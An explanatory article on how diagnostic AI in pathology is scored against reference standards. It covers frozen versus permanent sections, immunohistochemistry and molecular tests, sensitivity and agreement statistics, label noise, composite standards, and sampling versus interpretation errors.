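# Reference standards for validating diagnostic AI in pathology: postoperative histology, immunohistochemistry, molecular tests and blinded re-review

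## How a pathology diagnosis is made and how an AI is scored against it

Pathology is the branch of medicine that identifies disease by examining tissue, cells and body fluids. In cancer care, the pathologist's report contains the definitive diagnosis, and doctors use it to plan treatment. Many laboratories now scan their microscope slides, and developers train AI models on the scans to detect cancer, name its type or grade, or predict the result of a further laboratory test. Researchers measure how often a model is right by running it on cases that already have a diagnosis and counting the matches. That diagnosis is not always certain, because it came from pathologists and laboratories, usually in several stages, and the results of those stages sometimes differ.

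### From the operating room to the final report

During an operation to remove a suspected brain tumour, the surgeon may send a small piece of fresh tissue to the laboratory and wait for the result while the patient is still under anaesthetic. A technician freezes the tissue rapidly, cuts thin slices from it in a refrigerated instrument called a cryostat, and stains them to make a slide called a frozen section. A pathologist reads the slide under a microscope and reports back to the operating room. This takes about 15 to 20 minutes, according to *Pathology Reports*, the National Cancer Institute's explainer for patients. *Transforming molecular neuropathology for adult brain tumor patients in the UK* (Kurian, Wright and colleagues, 2025) found a mean of 25 minutes across 21 British centres in 2024, against a target of 20.

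The pathologist answers a narrow question at this stage, such as whether the tissue is malignant, whether tumour reaches the cut edge (the margin) or whether a lymph node contains cancer. Freezing is fast, but Winter, Schmitt and colleagues (2026) explain in *Comparative Analysis of Histomorphological Quality and Quantitative Cell Assessment* that the ice crystals it forms can damage the cells and blur their outlines. The pathologist also sees only a small sample of the lesion.

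Haematoxylin and eosin (H&E) is the routine stain for both frozen and later sections. Haematoxylin colours the cell nuclei blue-purple, and eosin colours the rest of the cell and the surrounding connective tissue pink. An H&E slide shows the shape of the cells and the architecture of the tissue, but it does not identify particular proteins or genes.

After the operation, the laboratory puts the remaining tissue, including any left from the frozen piece, into formalin, which stabilises the cells. A machine then draws out the water and replaces it with molten paraffin wax. The wax sets into a solid block, from which a technician cuts slices called permanent sections, typically four to five thousandths of a millimetre thick. Winter and colleagues put the paraffin step at 4 to 24 hours. According to the American Cancer Society's *Waiting for Your Biopsy or Cytology Test Results*, some routine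 results take a day or two, and a few days more if the pathologist wants to look at extra pieces of tissue.

Permanent sections preserve more detail than frozen ones, and the pathologist can examine more of the specimen because no surgeon is waiting. For most large specimens, though, the laboratory processes only selected areas. The laboratory can cut new sections from the wax block long afterwards, for a second opinion or a study.

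Pathologists can diagnose most cancers from routine sections stained with H&E. When H&E does not settle the diagnosis, the pathologist orders immunohistochemistry (IHC). A technician applies an antibody that binds to one protein, and a coloured marker shows which cells, if any, contain it. For example, if a tumour could be either a carcinoma or a lymphoma on H&E, finding proteins typical of lymphocytes points to lymphoma. A pathologist reads the IHC slides alongside the H&E. In the British centres, the first written report, which draws on IHC, took 5.3 days on average, against a standard of five working days. IHC can also be done during surgery, but this is less common. *Rapid Automated Immunohistochemistry on Frozen Sections Enables Real‐Time Surgical Pathology Decisions* describes a hospital department where it took about 21 extra minutes and pathologists gave the surgeon the H&E reading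 first.

Molecular tests examine the tumour's DNA or RNA. Sequencing reads the letters of selected genes or of the whole genome. Fluorescence in situ hybridization uses fluorescent probes to show whether a stretch of chromosome is missing or has moved. Methylation profiling records the pattern of chemical tags on the DNA, which differs between tumour types. Specialists in a genomics laboratory, often at another institution, run the test, interpret the data and send the pathologist a report. Results from an outside laboratory can take two to three weeks. *Quantifying the diagnostic time gap in precision oncology* examined a laboratory where sequencing took about 10 to 14 days, but the median molecular turnaround was 20 days because specimens also needed preparation, transport and sign-out.

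Finally, the pathologist combines tissue appearance, IHC and molecular results into an integrated diagnosis. The World Health Organization's 2021 classification made this the clinical standard for brain tumours. Two gliomas (tumours of the brain's supporting cells) can look alike on H&E and both carry a mutation in the IDH gene. If one has also lost particular arms of chromosomes 1 and 19, it is an oligodendroglioma; otherwise it is an astrocytoma. Kurian and colleagues found that the integrated diagnosis took 21 days on average in 2024. The turnaround standard is 14 days for a hospital that does its own molecular testing and 28 for one that sends the tissue out.

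A single brain tumour can therefore receive one diagnosis within half an hour, another within a week and a third after three weeks. Each is based on more evidence than the last, and a later diagnosis can overturn an earlier one.

### What the AI reads and what researchers compare it with

An AI model works from a whole-slide image, a scan of the entire stained slide at high magnification. The image is often more than 100,000 pixels in both width and height, according to *Artificial intelligence in digital pathology diagnosis and analysis* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2026). A person can zoom in and out of it as if changing lenses on a microscope. Depending on its purpose, a model may receive scans of frozen sections, permanent H&E sections or IHC slides.

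In diagnostic research, the index test is the test under evaluation. It may be the AI alone or a pathologist who uses the AI, and the two can differ in accuracy because the pathologist may overrule the software or accept its mistakes. The target condition is what the index test is meant to detect: a disease, a subtype, a stage, or a finding that should prompt treatment, such as tumour at the margin.

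The reference standard supplies the answers that researchers treat as correct. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates diagnostic devices, describes it in *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007) as the "best available method" for establishing whether the target condition is present. The standard can be one test or several, in which case it includes the rule for combining their results into one verdict. The verdict must not depend on the result of the index test, which here is the AI. Which method is best available depends on opinion and practice among doctors, laboratories and regulators, who sometimes have no consensus.

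Computer scientists usually call the reference standard "ground truth", a phrase from meteorology for an observation made on the ground rather than by remote sensing. "Gold standard", the older medical phrase, comes from monetary history. Tejani, Klontzas and Gatti (2024), in *Checklist for Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging (CLAIM)*, ask researchers to replace both with "reference standard", because "ground truth" implies that somebody knows the absolute truth, while a medical label may be uncertain. The change is also useful because people are more likely to ask about the error rate of a "standard" than of a "truth".

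### Calculating accuracy and agreement

When the only possible answers are positive and negative, the results of a comparison fit into a two-by-two table. The frozen section is a convenient example because hospitals routinely check it against the permanent section. *Experience With the Use of Intraoperative Diagnosis* (Sameer, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) reports this comparison for 228 samples at a cancer institute in Lucknow, India. The frozen-section reading is the index test, and the permanent-section diagnosis is the reference standard.

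| Frozen-section reading | Permanent section positive | Permanent section negative | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 74 (true positives) | 1 (false positive) | 75 |
| Negative | 8 (false negatives) | 145 (true negatives) | 153 |
| Total | 82 | 146 | 228 |

In a study of an AI model, the model's output would take the place of the frozen-section reading and the arithmetic would stay the same:

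- Sensitivity is the share of truly positive samples that the index test calls positive: 74/82, or 90.2%.
- Specificity is the share of truly negative samples that it calls negative: 145/146, or 99.3%.
- Positive predictive value is the share of positive calls that are correct: 74/75, or 98.7%.
- Negative predictive value is the share of negative calls that are correct: 145/153, or 94.8%.

Overall accuracy, the share of all samples in which the two readings match, is 219/228, or 96.1%. These figures are typical of frozen sections. *Discrepancies with Final Diagnosis in Head and Neck Intraoperative Frozen Section* (Albright, Isaacson and Robinson, 2026) cites earlier studies with major error rates of 1 to 4%.

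Predictive values depend heavily on how common the target condition is. In Lucknow, 36% of the samples were positive. If only 50 in 1,000 had been positive, with the same sensitivity and specificity, the pathologists would have correctly flagged about 45 samples and wrongly flagged six or seven, and the positive predictive value would have dropped from 98.7% to about 87%. An AI developer who tests a model on a collection rich in cancers will therefore report a higher positive predictive value than an ordinary hospital would see.

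FDA reserves the terms "sensitivity" and "specificity" for comparisons with a reference standard. Often researchers have only a comparator that falls short of the best available method, such as an older test or a single routine reading. They can still divide 74 by 82 and 145 by 146, but FDA asks them to call the results positive percent agreement and negative percent agreement. A sensitivity of 90.2% means that the index test detected 90.2% of the patients who had the condition, whereas a positive percent agreement of 90.2% means only that it was positive in 90.2% of the cases that were positive on the comparator. Without a reference standard, researchers can't calculate predictive values, because nobody has established which patients have the condition.

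Percent agreement also depends on which test is the comparator. If the permanent section were the test under evaluation and the frozen section the comparator, the same four counts would give a positive percent agreement of 74/75, or 98.7%. FDA therefore recommends that researchers state which calculation they performed.

Overall agreement is even less informative. In an FDA example, two tests each agree with the comparator in 96.5% of 572 subjects, but Test A detects 40 of the comparator's 59 positives (67.8%), while Test B detects 40 of 41 (97.6%). When the condition is uncommon, easy negatives make up most of the total, so a test can miss a third of the positives with little effect on overall agreement.

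Kappa is an attempt to correct overall agreement for luck. Two readers who each call 90% of slides benign, at random, will agree on 82% of them without looking. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance from the observed agreement, then divides by the largest improvement on chance that was possible:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. In the Lucknow table, the observed agreement is 0.961 and the chance agreement is 0.548, which gives a kappa of 0.91. Kappa suits comparisons between two pathologists when neither can be treated as the standard. It summarizes a diagnostic test poorly because it treats a missed cancer and a false alarm alike, which is why tests A and B in FDA's example both have a kappa of 0.78. It also changes with the proportion of positive cases, so kappas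 from studies with different case mixes are hard to compare.

### When the comparator is wrong

All of the accuracy calculations rely on the reference standard detecting the patient's true disease state, an assumption that Fierenz, Akacha and colleagues (2025) state in *The Estimand Framework in Diagnostic Accuracy Studies*. In pathology, this assumption is never fully met. The American Cancer Society tells patients that a cancer diagnosis often depends on the pathologist's professional opinion, and that some cancers have features that are very hard to recognise. The tissue section on the slide may not include the tumour, an antibody may stain poorly, and formalin breaks up the DNA that a molecular test needs.

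FDA's guidance contains an invented example of 220 subjects whose true condition is known. A new test and an imperfect comparator agree on 211 of them and disagree on nine. The new test was right in eight of the nine disagreements, but a researcher who trusted the comparator would count all nine as errors by the new test. The new test made eight errors in total, and seven were among the 211 agreements, where the comparator had made the same mistake, so comparing the two tests would not reveal them. The new test detected 40 of the 44 subjects the comparator called positive (90.9%), but only 44 of the 51 who truly had the condition (86.3%).

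The 90.9% figure depends on both the new test and the comparator. A better or worse comparator would change the figure even if the new test stayed the same, and this is also true of any accuracy that a developer reports for an AI model. The 95% confidence interval around the Lucknow sensitivity, about 82% to 95%, accounts only for chance in which samples were included. A study ten times the size would narrow the interval but would not remove the effect of the comparator's errors.

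## Deciding what counts as the correct diagnosis

An AI and its comparator can disagree without either being mistaken. A slide may contain no tumour although the patient has one, and a pathologist may give the same answer as most colleagues would and still be wrong about the disease. Before anyone reads a slide, researchers have to decide whether the study will judge the AI against what the slide shows, what most pathologists would diagnose, or what disease the patient has.

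### The slide, the patient or the pathologist's opinion

Chen, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic yield of intraoperative frozen sections obtained through robot-assisted stereotactic biopsy*, reviewed 89 needle biopsies of brain lesions at a hospital in Guangzhou, China. The first frozen section was negative in 18 of them. The surgeons then changed the depth or the target of the needle, and in 11 of the 18 a later section was positive. An AI that also called those 11 first sections negative would probably have been right all 11 times if the target condition is tumour on the slide, but would have missed 11 tumours if it is tumour in the patient.

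A third possible target is the answer a competent pathologist would report. Friends of Cancer Research's *Considerations for Developing Reference Data Sets for Digital Pathology Biomarkers* (2025), a discussion document from a US advocacy group, distinguishes accuracy from interchangeability. Accuracy requires a reference widely accepted as true. Interchangeability requires only that the model's scores fall within the range of scores several pathologists give. Interchangeability is easier to establish, but an interchangeable model can share the pathologists' mistakes.

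The choice of reference standard also determines which questions are fair. In *ALPaCA*, Gao, He and colleagues (2026) tested a language model that answers questions about whole-slide images. They derived 1,641 open-ended test questions from pathology reports and notes, but expert pathologists judged only 1,357 answerable from the slide. Many of the other 284 concerned the tumour's stage or margins, which a pathologist works out from several slides and the specimen itself. Counting wrong answers to these as diagnostic errors would penalise the model for lacking information it was not given.

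### Cell, slide, specimen or patient

Researchers also have to choose which unit to count. In Mohs surgery, a surgeon removes skin cancer in thin layers and has each layer examined on slides before deciding whether to cut further, so the slide is a sensible unit. In *Detection of basal cell carcinoma on whole-slide images from Mohs micrographic surgery*, two readers labelled 995 slides positive or negative for tumour. They also outlined the tumour on the 113 positive slides in the test set, which makes it possible to check whether the AI found the right area.

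Labels can become wrong when researchers copy them from one unit to another, such as from a case to its slides. A case of pancreatic cancer may include slides with no tumour or mostly dead tissue, and the case's diagnosis is wrong for those slides. *An Iterative, Pathologist-in-the-Loop Workflow for Generation of Clinical-Grade Synthetic Pathology Images* describes how researchers cleaned their training data by dropping any slide on which a model recognised the case's diagnosis in less than half of the marked tissue. In a test set, the same filter could remove the slides that are hardest for an AI to classify and so raise its apparent accuracy.

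Measured accuracy also depends on whether results are counted per slide or per specimen. Suppose an AI has a specificity of 98% per slide, and a tumour-free specimen fills ten slides. If one positive slide makes the specimen positive and the errors are independent, the AI correctly clears only 0.98¹⁰, or 82%, of tumour-free specimens. Its sensitivity may be higher per specimen than per slide, since it has several chances to find the tumour. Studies also need a rule for patients with more than one lesion. Chen and colleagues studied 97 target lesions in 87 patients. One patient had a high-grade glioma at one target and a low-grade glioma at the other, and the researchers recorded the higher grade.

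### How intended use settles the choice

The decision that the AI will inform usually points to the target, the unit and a suitable reference:

| Intended use | Target | Unit | Possible reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell a Mohs surgeon whether to cut further | Tumour on this slide | Slide | New reading of the same slide |
| Direct a pathologist to suspicious areas | Location of tumour | Region | Outlines drawn by pathologists |
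| Name a brain tumour during surgery | The patient's disease | Patient | Integrated diagnosis |
| Score a stain in a pathologist's place | The score pathologists would give | Specimen | Scores from several pathologists |
| Select patients for a drug | Benefit from treatment | Patient | Outcomes in a treatment trial |

Finding more disease is not always useful. In *Target practice*, Lord, Staub and colleagues (2011) advise clinicians to ask how well a test detects disease that will benefit from intervention, rather than any disease at all. The right mix of test cases also depends on how the model will be used. Friends of Cancer Research suggest a broad range of cases for a model that will work alone, and more borderline cases, where pathologists' diagnoses vary most, for one that assists a pathologist.

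Fierenz and colleagues ask researchers to specify five things in advance: the population, the target condition, the index test, the accuracy measure, and the handling of events that interfere with the test, such as an unreadable image. Researchers often drop cases with such events, which can leave an easier set of cases than a hospital would see.

### Where the labels come from

The easiest label to obtain is the diagnosis in the archived report. The pathologist who wrote it could examine the whole specimen, order stains and consult the patient's history, and usually had not seen any AI output. But reports go out of date. According to *Two-decade clinicopathological spectrum of gliomas at a tertiary center in LMIC*, a diagnosis from tissue appearance alone now counts as incomplete for a diffuse glioma, one whose cells infiltrate the surrounding brain. Some reports are also wrong. Gao and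 colleagues traced most of their model's errors on one type of oesophageal tissue to a single case, in which the original note listed a layer of tissue as absent but expert reviewers found it on the slide.

A patient may also have several reports. In *Comprehensive testing of large language models for extraction of structured data* (Grothey, Odenkirchen and colleagues, 2025), 239 of the 340 prostate cancer patients had at least two. The study prioritized the latest report, which usually included further results such as IHC, and used earlier ones only for missing items.

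Most reports are free text, so somebody has to turn them into labels. Shankar, Sundar and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of large language models for extracting clinical data*, cite error rates of 5 to 20% for experienced people who do this by hand. In the nine studies of breast cancer reports they reviewed, the best language model in each reached 87.7 to 97.4% accuracy, though the tasks differed too much for direct comparison. Grothey and colleagues found over 97% accuracy for both GPT-4 and the freely downloadable Llama 3 70B on 11 items from prostate reports.

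*Leveraging large language models for structured information extraction from pathology reports* (Balasubramanian, Adams and colleagues, 2025) compared a trained person with GPT-4o on the same 111 breast cancer reports. The person was right on 95.4% of items and GPT-4o on 96.1%, a difference that could easily be chance. Both figures may be too high, because the researchers accepted any answer on which the person and GPT-4o agreed, including shared mistakes, and asked experts to settle only the disagreements. This also gave GPT-4o an advantage over the other models in the study, whose answers did not help to form the standard.

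Accuracy varies with the type of information in the report. Posta, Figler and colleagues (2026), in *A Secure, Scalable Large Language Model–Based System (CIDER)*, compared a language model with a hand-made database for 2,073 Hungarian reports. The two matched on 95.6% of tumour (T) stages and 92.4% of lymph node (N) stages, but on only 87.5% of tissue diagnoses and 78.1% of tumour sizes. The database was missing T stages for 1,136 patients, and the model produced one for 713 of them.

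When researchers investigate mismatches between a model's output and the human labels, they often find errors in the labels. In *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms*, a study of radiotherapy notes, about 7.5% of the routinely entered test data did not match the values from a manual review. Sometimes the problem is in the report itself, and *A software pipeline for medical information extraction with large language models* mentions a report that listed the margin as negative with carcinoma less than 1 mm away, which many pathologists would call positive.

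A label extracted accurately from a report is still wrong if the report's diagnosis is wrong. *Who labels best?* tested extraction from radiology reports, using the reports' text as its reference rather than the scans. If 97% of reports were right and a model extracted 96% of them correctly, with independent errors, about 93% of the labels would come from correct reports that were also extracted correctly.

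When a condition is rare, a small rate of false positive labels can greatly lower an AI's measured sensitivity. Chavoshi, Trivedi and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations*, simulated an AI that makes no mistakes. If 100 of 1,000 cases are positive, labels with perfect sensitivity but 90% specificity wrongly mark 90 of the 900 negatives as positive. The AI then agrees with only 100 of the 190 labelled positives, so its measured sensitivity is 53%. One practical response is to have a person check every positive label, which here means 190 reports instead of 1,000.

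Pathologists can make a new diagnosis without relying on the old report. They apply current criteria to the same images that the AI receives, without seeing its answers. However, their time is expensive, and Friends of Cancer Research warns that the choice of pathologists affects the result. Reviewers who see only one slide also lack the clinical details and extra stains that the first pathologist had. Some categories are too fine for people to score consistently. Friends of Cancer Research gives the example of "ultra-low" HER2, a very faint stain for a protein that several breast cancer drugs target.

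An additional laboratory test can replace opinion with a measurement. For example, researchers might measure RNA to check a model that scores a protein stain. However, the new test uses up tissue and may not be standardised either. It may also measure something slightly different, since RNA and protein levels in a cell do not always match.

The patient's outcome is the reference standard least directly tied to the slide, but it is often the one that matters most. A new AI marker may have no scoring guidelines, so pathologists cannot say what the correct score is, and researchers have to test whether the marker predicts recurrence, survival or response to a drug. Outcomes can take years to observe, and treatment alters them. To show that a marker identifies the patients whom a drug helps, researchers need to compare outcomes with and without the drug in both marker-positive and marker-negative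 patients. Many trials enrol only marker-positive patients, so they cannot show this. A standard based on response to one drug may also apply only to that drug.

Follow-up can also provide evidence that a disease was absent. In breast screening, according to *Sample size calculation for data reliability and diagnostic performance*, researchers accept two years without cancer as the reference for a negative mammogram and use histology for a positive one. Requiring histology for everyone would limit studies to women referred for biopsy or surgery. However, follow-up and histology make different errors, so the references for the two groups differ in quality.

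### Combining two imperfect tests

Researchers who don't trust any single test can combine several into a composite reference standard. *Value of composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (Naaktgeboren, Bertens and colleagues, 2013) defines this as a fixed rule that assigns a final diagnosis to every possible combination of test results. The simplest rules use two tests, each either positive or negative. The "either positive" rule counts a patient as diseased if at least one test is positive, while the "both positive" rule requires two positive results.

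Suppose that the question is whether a lymph node contains cancer. H&E has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, IHC has 95% for both, and their errors are independent. "Either positive" misses a cancer only when both tests miss it, which happens in 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of cancers. It clears a healthy node only when both tests are negative. Therefore:

- Either positive: sensitivity = 1 − (0.10 × 0.05) = 99.5%; specificity = 0.98 × 0.95 = 93.1%.
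- Both positive: sensitivity = 0.90 × 0.95 = 85.5%; specificity = 1 − (0.02 × 0.05) = 99.9%.

The better rule depends on how common cancer is:

| Reference | Sensitivity | Specificity | Wrong labels per 1,000 nodes if 20% have cancer | If 60% have cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H&E alone | 90% | 98% | 36 | 68 |
| IHC alone | 95% | 95% | 50 | 50 |
| Either positive | 99.5% | 93.1% | 56 | 31 |
| Both positive | 85.5% | 99.9% | 30 | 87 |

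At 20% prevalence, "either positive" is the worst of the four references, although it uses more information than H&E or IHC alone. A perfect AI would have a measured sensitivity of 78% against it, because 55 of the 254 nodes labelled positive would be healthy. Against "both positive", the same AI would have a measured sensitivity of 99.5% and a specificity of 96.5%.

Adding tests can make a composite reference standard worse. A third test with 95% sensitivity and specificity would raise the sensitivity of the "either positive" rule from 99.5% to just under 100%, but lower its specificity from 93.1% to 88.4%. *Bias due to composite reference standards in diagnostic accuracy studies* (Schiller, van Smeden and colleagues, 2015) concludes that this rule is sure to improve on a single test only if every component has perfect specificity and the composite's errors are independent of the index test's.

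Independence is a strong assumption in pathology. If the laboratory cut both sections from a part of the node without tumour, H&E and IHC will both miss the cancer. In the worst case, H&E misses every cancer that IHC misses, and the sensitivity of "either positive" is 95%, the same as IHC alone. Naaktgeboren and colleagues recommend using tests that examine different biological aspects of the disease, and blinding readers to the other results if knowing them could influence the reading. An AI that reads H&E may also make errors on the same cases as the pathologist who supplied the H&E component, and these shared errors make the AI look better than it is.

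*Concerns about composite reference standards in diagnostic research* (2018) argues for using latent class models instead. These statistical models treat the true disease state as unknown and allow for the accuracy of each test, whereas a composite rule classifies every case as diseased or not. Composites remain popular. In *When and how to replace a new reference standard for medical tests*, White, Langendam and colleagues found six studies that established a new reference standard for a particular condition, and five used a composite. A fixed rule is easy to explain and repeat, which is an advantage if the researchers wrote it before the study and publish the number of patients with each combination of results.

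### A sample hierarchy for an adult brain tumour

Pathologists rarely give every test equal weight. In breast cancer, an intermediate HER2 stain (2+) is inconclusive, so in situ hybridization determines the result. Such a hierarchy is still a composite rule if it is fixed in advance and is the same for all patients.

The example below is for an adult with a suspected diffuse glioma. Steps 2 to 4 follow the World Health Organization criteria described in *The Price of Precision* and *Next generation sequencing of high-grade adult-type diffuse glioma in the Netherlands*. The way the example handles failures and conflicts is workable, but another study might handle them differently.

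1. **Check the tissue.** Pathologists confirm on H&E, with IHC if necessary, that the section contains a diffuse glioma. Another tumour, such as a lymphoma, goes to a separate rule. If no block contains any of the lesion, the label is "non-diagnostic".
2. **Establish IDH status.** The laboratory stains for the most common IDH mutation, R132H in the IDH1 gene. A clear positive means IDH-mutant. After a negative or doubtful stain, the laboratory sequences IDH1 and IDH2, and the sequencing result overrides the stain.
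3. **If IDH is mutated, test chromosome arms 1p and 19q.** Loss of both whole arms makes the tumour an oligodendroglioma, and pathologists grade it 2 or 3 by its appearance. Without that loss it is an astrocytoma. An astrocytoma that has lost both copies of CDKN2A/B is grade 4, however harmless it looks. Pathologists grade the others 2 to 4 by appearance.
4. **If IDH is normal, test the histone H3 genes.** A tumour with an H3 mutation goes to a separate rule. If H3 is normal, the tumour is a glioblastoma, grade 4, when the section shows dead tissue (necrosis) or abnormal growth of small blood vessels. It is also a glioblastoma if the laboratory finds a TERT promoter mutation, extra copies of EGFR, or a gain of chromosome 7 with a loss of chromosome 10.
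5. **If a test fails, repeat it on another block.** If it fails again and the missing result could change the diagnosis, the label is "diffuse glioma, NOS" (not otherwise specified). A failed TERT test does not matter if the tumour already has extra copies of EGFR.
6. **If valid results conflict, check for a sample mix-up and repeat the tests.** If the conflict remains, or the results fit no category, the label is "diffuse glioma, NEC" (not elsewhere classified).

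Keeping the suffixes NOS and NEC separate shows readers whether information was missing (NOS) or contradictory (NEC), as *Characterization of High-Grade Glial and Related Neuroepithelial Tumors Using the AOSNP-ADAPTR Framework* describes. Researchers should also record which results came from a stain and which from a direct DNA test, a distinction that *Molecular Reclassification of Diffuse Gliomas* stresses for IDH and two other genes.

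Methylation profiling fails to match a tumour class, or conflicts with the routine diagnosis, often enough to affect a study's results. In *Methylation profiling and alternative classification approaches*, Weber, Hench and colleagues (2026) examined needle biopsy samples of about one cubic millimetre from 237 patients. Of 232 usable methylation profiles, 22 (9.5%) had a score below 0.3, too low to match any tumour class. The researchers compared methylation with the routine diagnosis in 224 cases and found conflicts in 24 (10.7%). Methylation suggested a more malignant tumour in 15 of these and a less malignant one in nine. Adding methylation to the hierarchy and letting it override everything else would change those 24 labels, while sending every conflict to NEC would lose a precise label for about one case in ten.

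### Scoring answers that are partly right

Even with a firm reference label, an answer can be partly correct. An AI might recognise a glioma but give the wrong grade, or stop at "glioma" when the reference is "oligodendroglioma, grade 3". Chen and colleagues faced this problem when they compared their frozen-section results with the final diagnoses, and they sorted the results into three categories:

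- **Confirmed diagnosis:** the tumour and its grade both matched the final diagnosis (73 biopsies).
- **Tentative diagnosis:** the pathologist recognised the nature of the lesion, but the classification or grade was incomplete, in some cases because it required a molecular test that was not available during surgery (8 biopsies).
- **Misdiagnosis:** a false positive, a false negative or the wrong tumour (8 biopsies).

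Chen and colleagues counted both confirmed and tentative diagnoses as correct, which gives an accuracy of 81/89, or 91%. Counting only confirmed diagnoses lowers it to 73/89, or 82%. (One of their tables has 74 confirmed and 7 tentative diagnoses, which leaves the 91% unchanged.) The higher figure is relevant to a surgeon who wants to know whether the needle has reached the tumour, but it would mislead one who plans to act on the grade.

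These categories do not clearly cover wrong grades. "Glioma, grade to follow" is incomplete, but "glioma, grade 2" for a grade 4 tumour is wrong. It is safer to give wrong grades a separate category. In a hypothetical set of 100 tumours, 70 answers might be exact, 12 correct but incomplete, 10 in the right family with the wrong grade, and 8 in the wrong family. Accuracy could then be 70%, 82% or 92%, depending on which answers the researchers count as correct. If they publish all four counts, readers can calculate accuracy using whichever definition they prefer.

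The difference can be much larger than in the brain biopsies. Gao and colleagues used a second language model to mark the answers to their open-ended questions, and it marked 46% as totally correct and 71% as at least partly correct. Pathologists who reviewed the marking upgraded some answers that were right but less specific than the label, such as "lung adenocarcinoma" for a particular subtype of it. Posta and colleagues were stricter and counted the more detailed answer "pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma" as a mismatch when the database said only "adenocarcinoma".

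Grades have an order, so researchers can also report how far off an answer was, and in which direction. In *Retrieval-Augmented Generation-Enabled Multimodal Large Language Model for Histopathologic Grading*, an AI sorted 60 skin cancers into well, moderately and poorly differentiated grades, and matched a dermatopathologist on 54. The other six were each off by one grade, with four too low (less aggressive) and two too high. Exact-match accuracy counts these errors equally, but a grade that is too low could lead to too little treatment, so researchers should report the two directions separately.

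## Judging an intraoperative or biopsy reading by the postoperative sections

Most studies of AI on frozen sections take the correct answer from the permanent sections. Hospitals make this comparison routinely, so they have years of paired results on file. However, the permanent sections often come from tissue that was never on the frozen slide, which weakens the comparison.

### Why permanent sections are the usual reference

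Permanent sections preserve detail better than frozen sections, which can change what a reader finds. In pig skin, Winter and colleagues counted more lymphocytes and blood vessels in paraffin sections than in frozen ones, although the same cells were often present in the frozen sections.

Permanent sections also cover more of the specimen. *Optimizing surgical decision-making for lung adenocarcinoma by preoperatively identifying pathological high-risk factors* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes the routine for early lung cancers at a Beijing hospital. During surgery, the laboratory usually freezes one or two tissue blocks. Afterwards, it processes at least two blocks that cover the whole tumour, and adds deeper cuts and stains where the pathologists are unsure.

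The extra tissue made a large difference in their prospective study of 200 patients. The researchers looked for features that make it risky to remove only a small part of the lung: high-grade growth patterns in more than 5% of the tumour, or tumour cells spread through the air spaces. The permanent sections showed them in 96 patients, and the frozen sections missed 39 of these, a sensitivity of 59%. An AI that read CT scans taken before surgery had a sensitivity of 82%, but its specificity was lower (75% against 92%). A CT scan covers the whole tumour, as the permanent sections do, whereas the pathologist reading the frozen section had only a sample, and a growth pattern that makes up 6% of a tumour can easily be absent from one or two blocks.

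Slides from a biopsy taken before surgery are usually permanent sections already, so the later operation provides more tissue but not better-preserved cells.

### Separating sampling errors from interpretation errors

A frozen section can miss a cancer because there is no tumour on the slide, which is a sampling error, or because the reader doesn't recognise the tumour that is there, which is an interpretation error. A better reader, human or AI, can prevent interpretation errors but not sampling errors.

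Suppose surgeons send one frozen section from each of 100 patients. The permanent sections show cancer in 12 patients, but only 8 of their frozen slides contain tumour. Model A flags all 8 of those slides, model B flags 6 of them, and neither flags any other slide.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity per slide | 8/8 = 100% | 6/8 = 75% |
| Sensitivity per patient | 8/12 = 67% | 6/12 = 50% |
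| Interpretation errors | 0 | 2 |
| Sampling errors | 4 | 4 |

The figure per slide tells a developer how well the model reads the slides it receives, but a surgeon needs the figure per patient to know how many cancers the procedure will find. Model A reads every slide correctly, yet four of the 92 patients with a negative result have cancer.

The two figures are connected:

sensitivity per patient = share of cancers with tumour on the slide × sensitivity per slide

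For model B, sensitivity per patient is 8/12 × 6/8, or 50%. The first factor depends on the surgeon and the laboratory. If another hospital froze more tissue and captured tumour from 11 of the 12 patients, model A's sensitivity per patient would rise from 67% to 92% with no change to the model. Comparing two models by per-patient results from different hospitals can therefore be misleading.

To distinguish misinterpretation from sampling error, a pathologist re-examines the frozen slide in each case where the frozen and permanent diagnoses differ. If tumour is visible, the first reader misinterpreted the slide; otherwise, the sampling missed it. The pathologist should preferably do this without knowing the permanent result, because a few blurred cells look more suspicious to someone who knows the patient has cancer.

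Albright and colleagues sorted errors in this way for 1,844 head and neck cases at the University of Iowa. They found 48 discrepancies serious enough to have altered the operation:

- In 14 cases, the abnormal tissue was in a part of the specimen that nobody had frozen.
- In 9 cases, it was deeper in the frozen block and appeared only when the laboratory cut further.
- In 23 cases, the pathologist had misread the frozen slide.
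- In 2 cases, the cause was technical, such as a misunderstanding about the ink on a margin.

An AI that read the same slides perfectly could have prevented about half of these errors. The share may be lower, because three of the 23 misreadings confused thyroid and parathyroid tissue that pathologists needed IHC to tell apart.

Having several pathologists read the same slide can also reveal interpretation errors. In *A multicenter proof-of-concept study on deep learning-based intraoperative discrimination*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2024) tested LGNet, a model that distinguishes brain lymphoma from glioma on frozen slides. Among slides from 686 patients at outside hospitals, it misclassified 78. All the pathologists in the study classified 54 of those correctly, so these slides contained enough information and the error was in the model's reading. The other 24 errors are harder to explain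 because each slide was also misclassified by at least one pathologist.

Apparent false positives need the same check. Cutting the frozen section can use up a very small tumour deposit, leaving none for the permanent sections. If an AI correctly found the deposit on the frozen slide, its result would then look like a false positive. A sensible rule is to count the patient as positive if either the frozen or the permanent sections contain tumour. Albright and colleagues report that their surgeons already treat tumour at any level of a frozen block as a positive margin.

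### When the readings come from different pieces

Some AI models read images that a device in or near the operating room makes of fresh, unfrozen tissue. Comparing such a device with the frozen section usually requires dividing the specimen, and the pieces may not contain the same tissue.

*Near real-time intraoperative brain tumor diagnosis using stimulated Raman histology* (Hollon, Pandian and colleagues, 2020) reports an influential early trial at three US centres. Stimulated Raman histology uses lasers to form an image from the vibrations of molecules such as fats and proteins. The researchers split brain tumour specimens from 278 patients and assigned the pieces at random. Pathologists read one piece by conventional methods, and a neural network classified the Raman image of the other. The reference was the patient's final clinical diagnosis.

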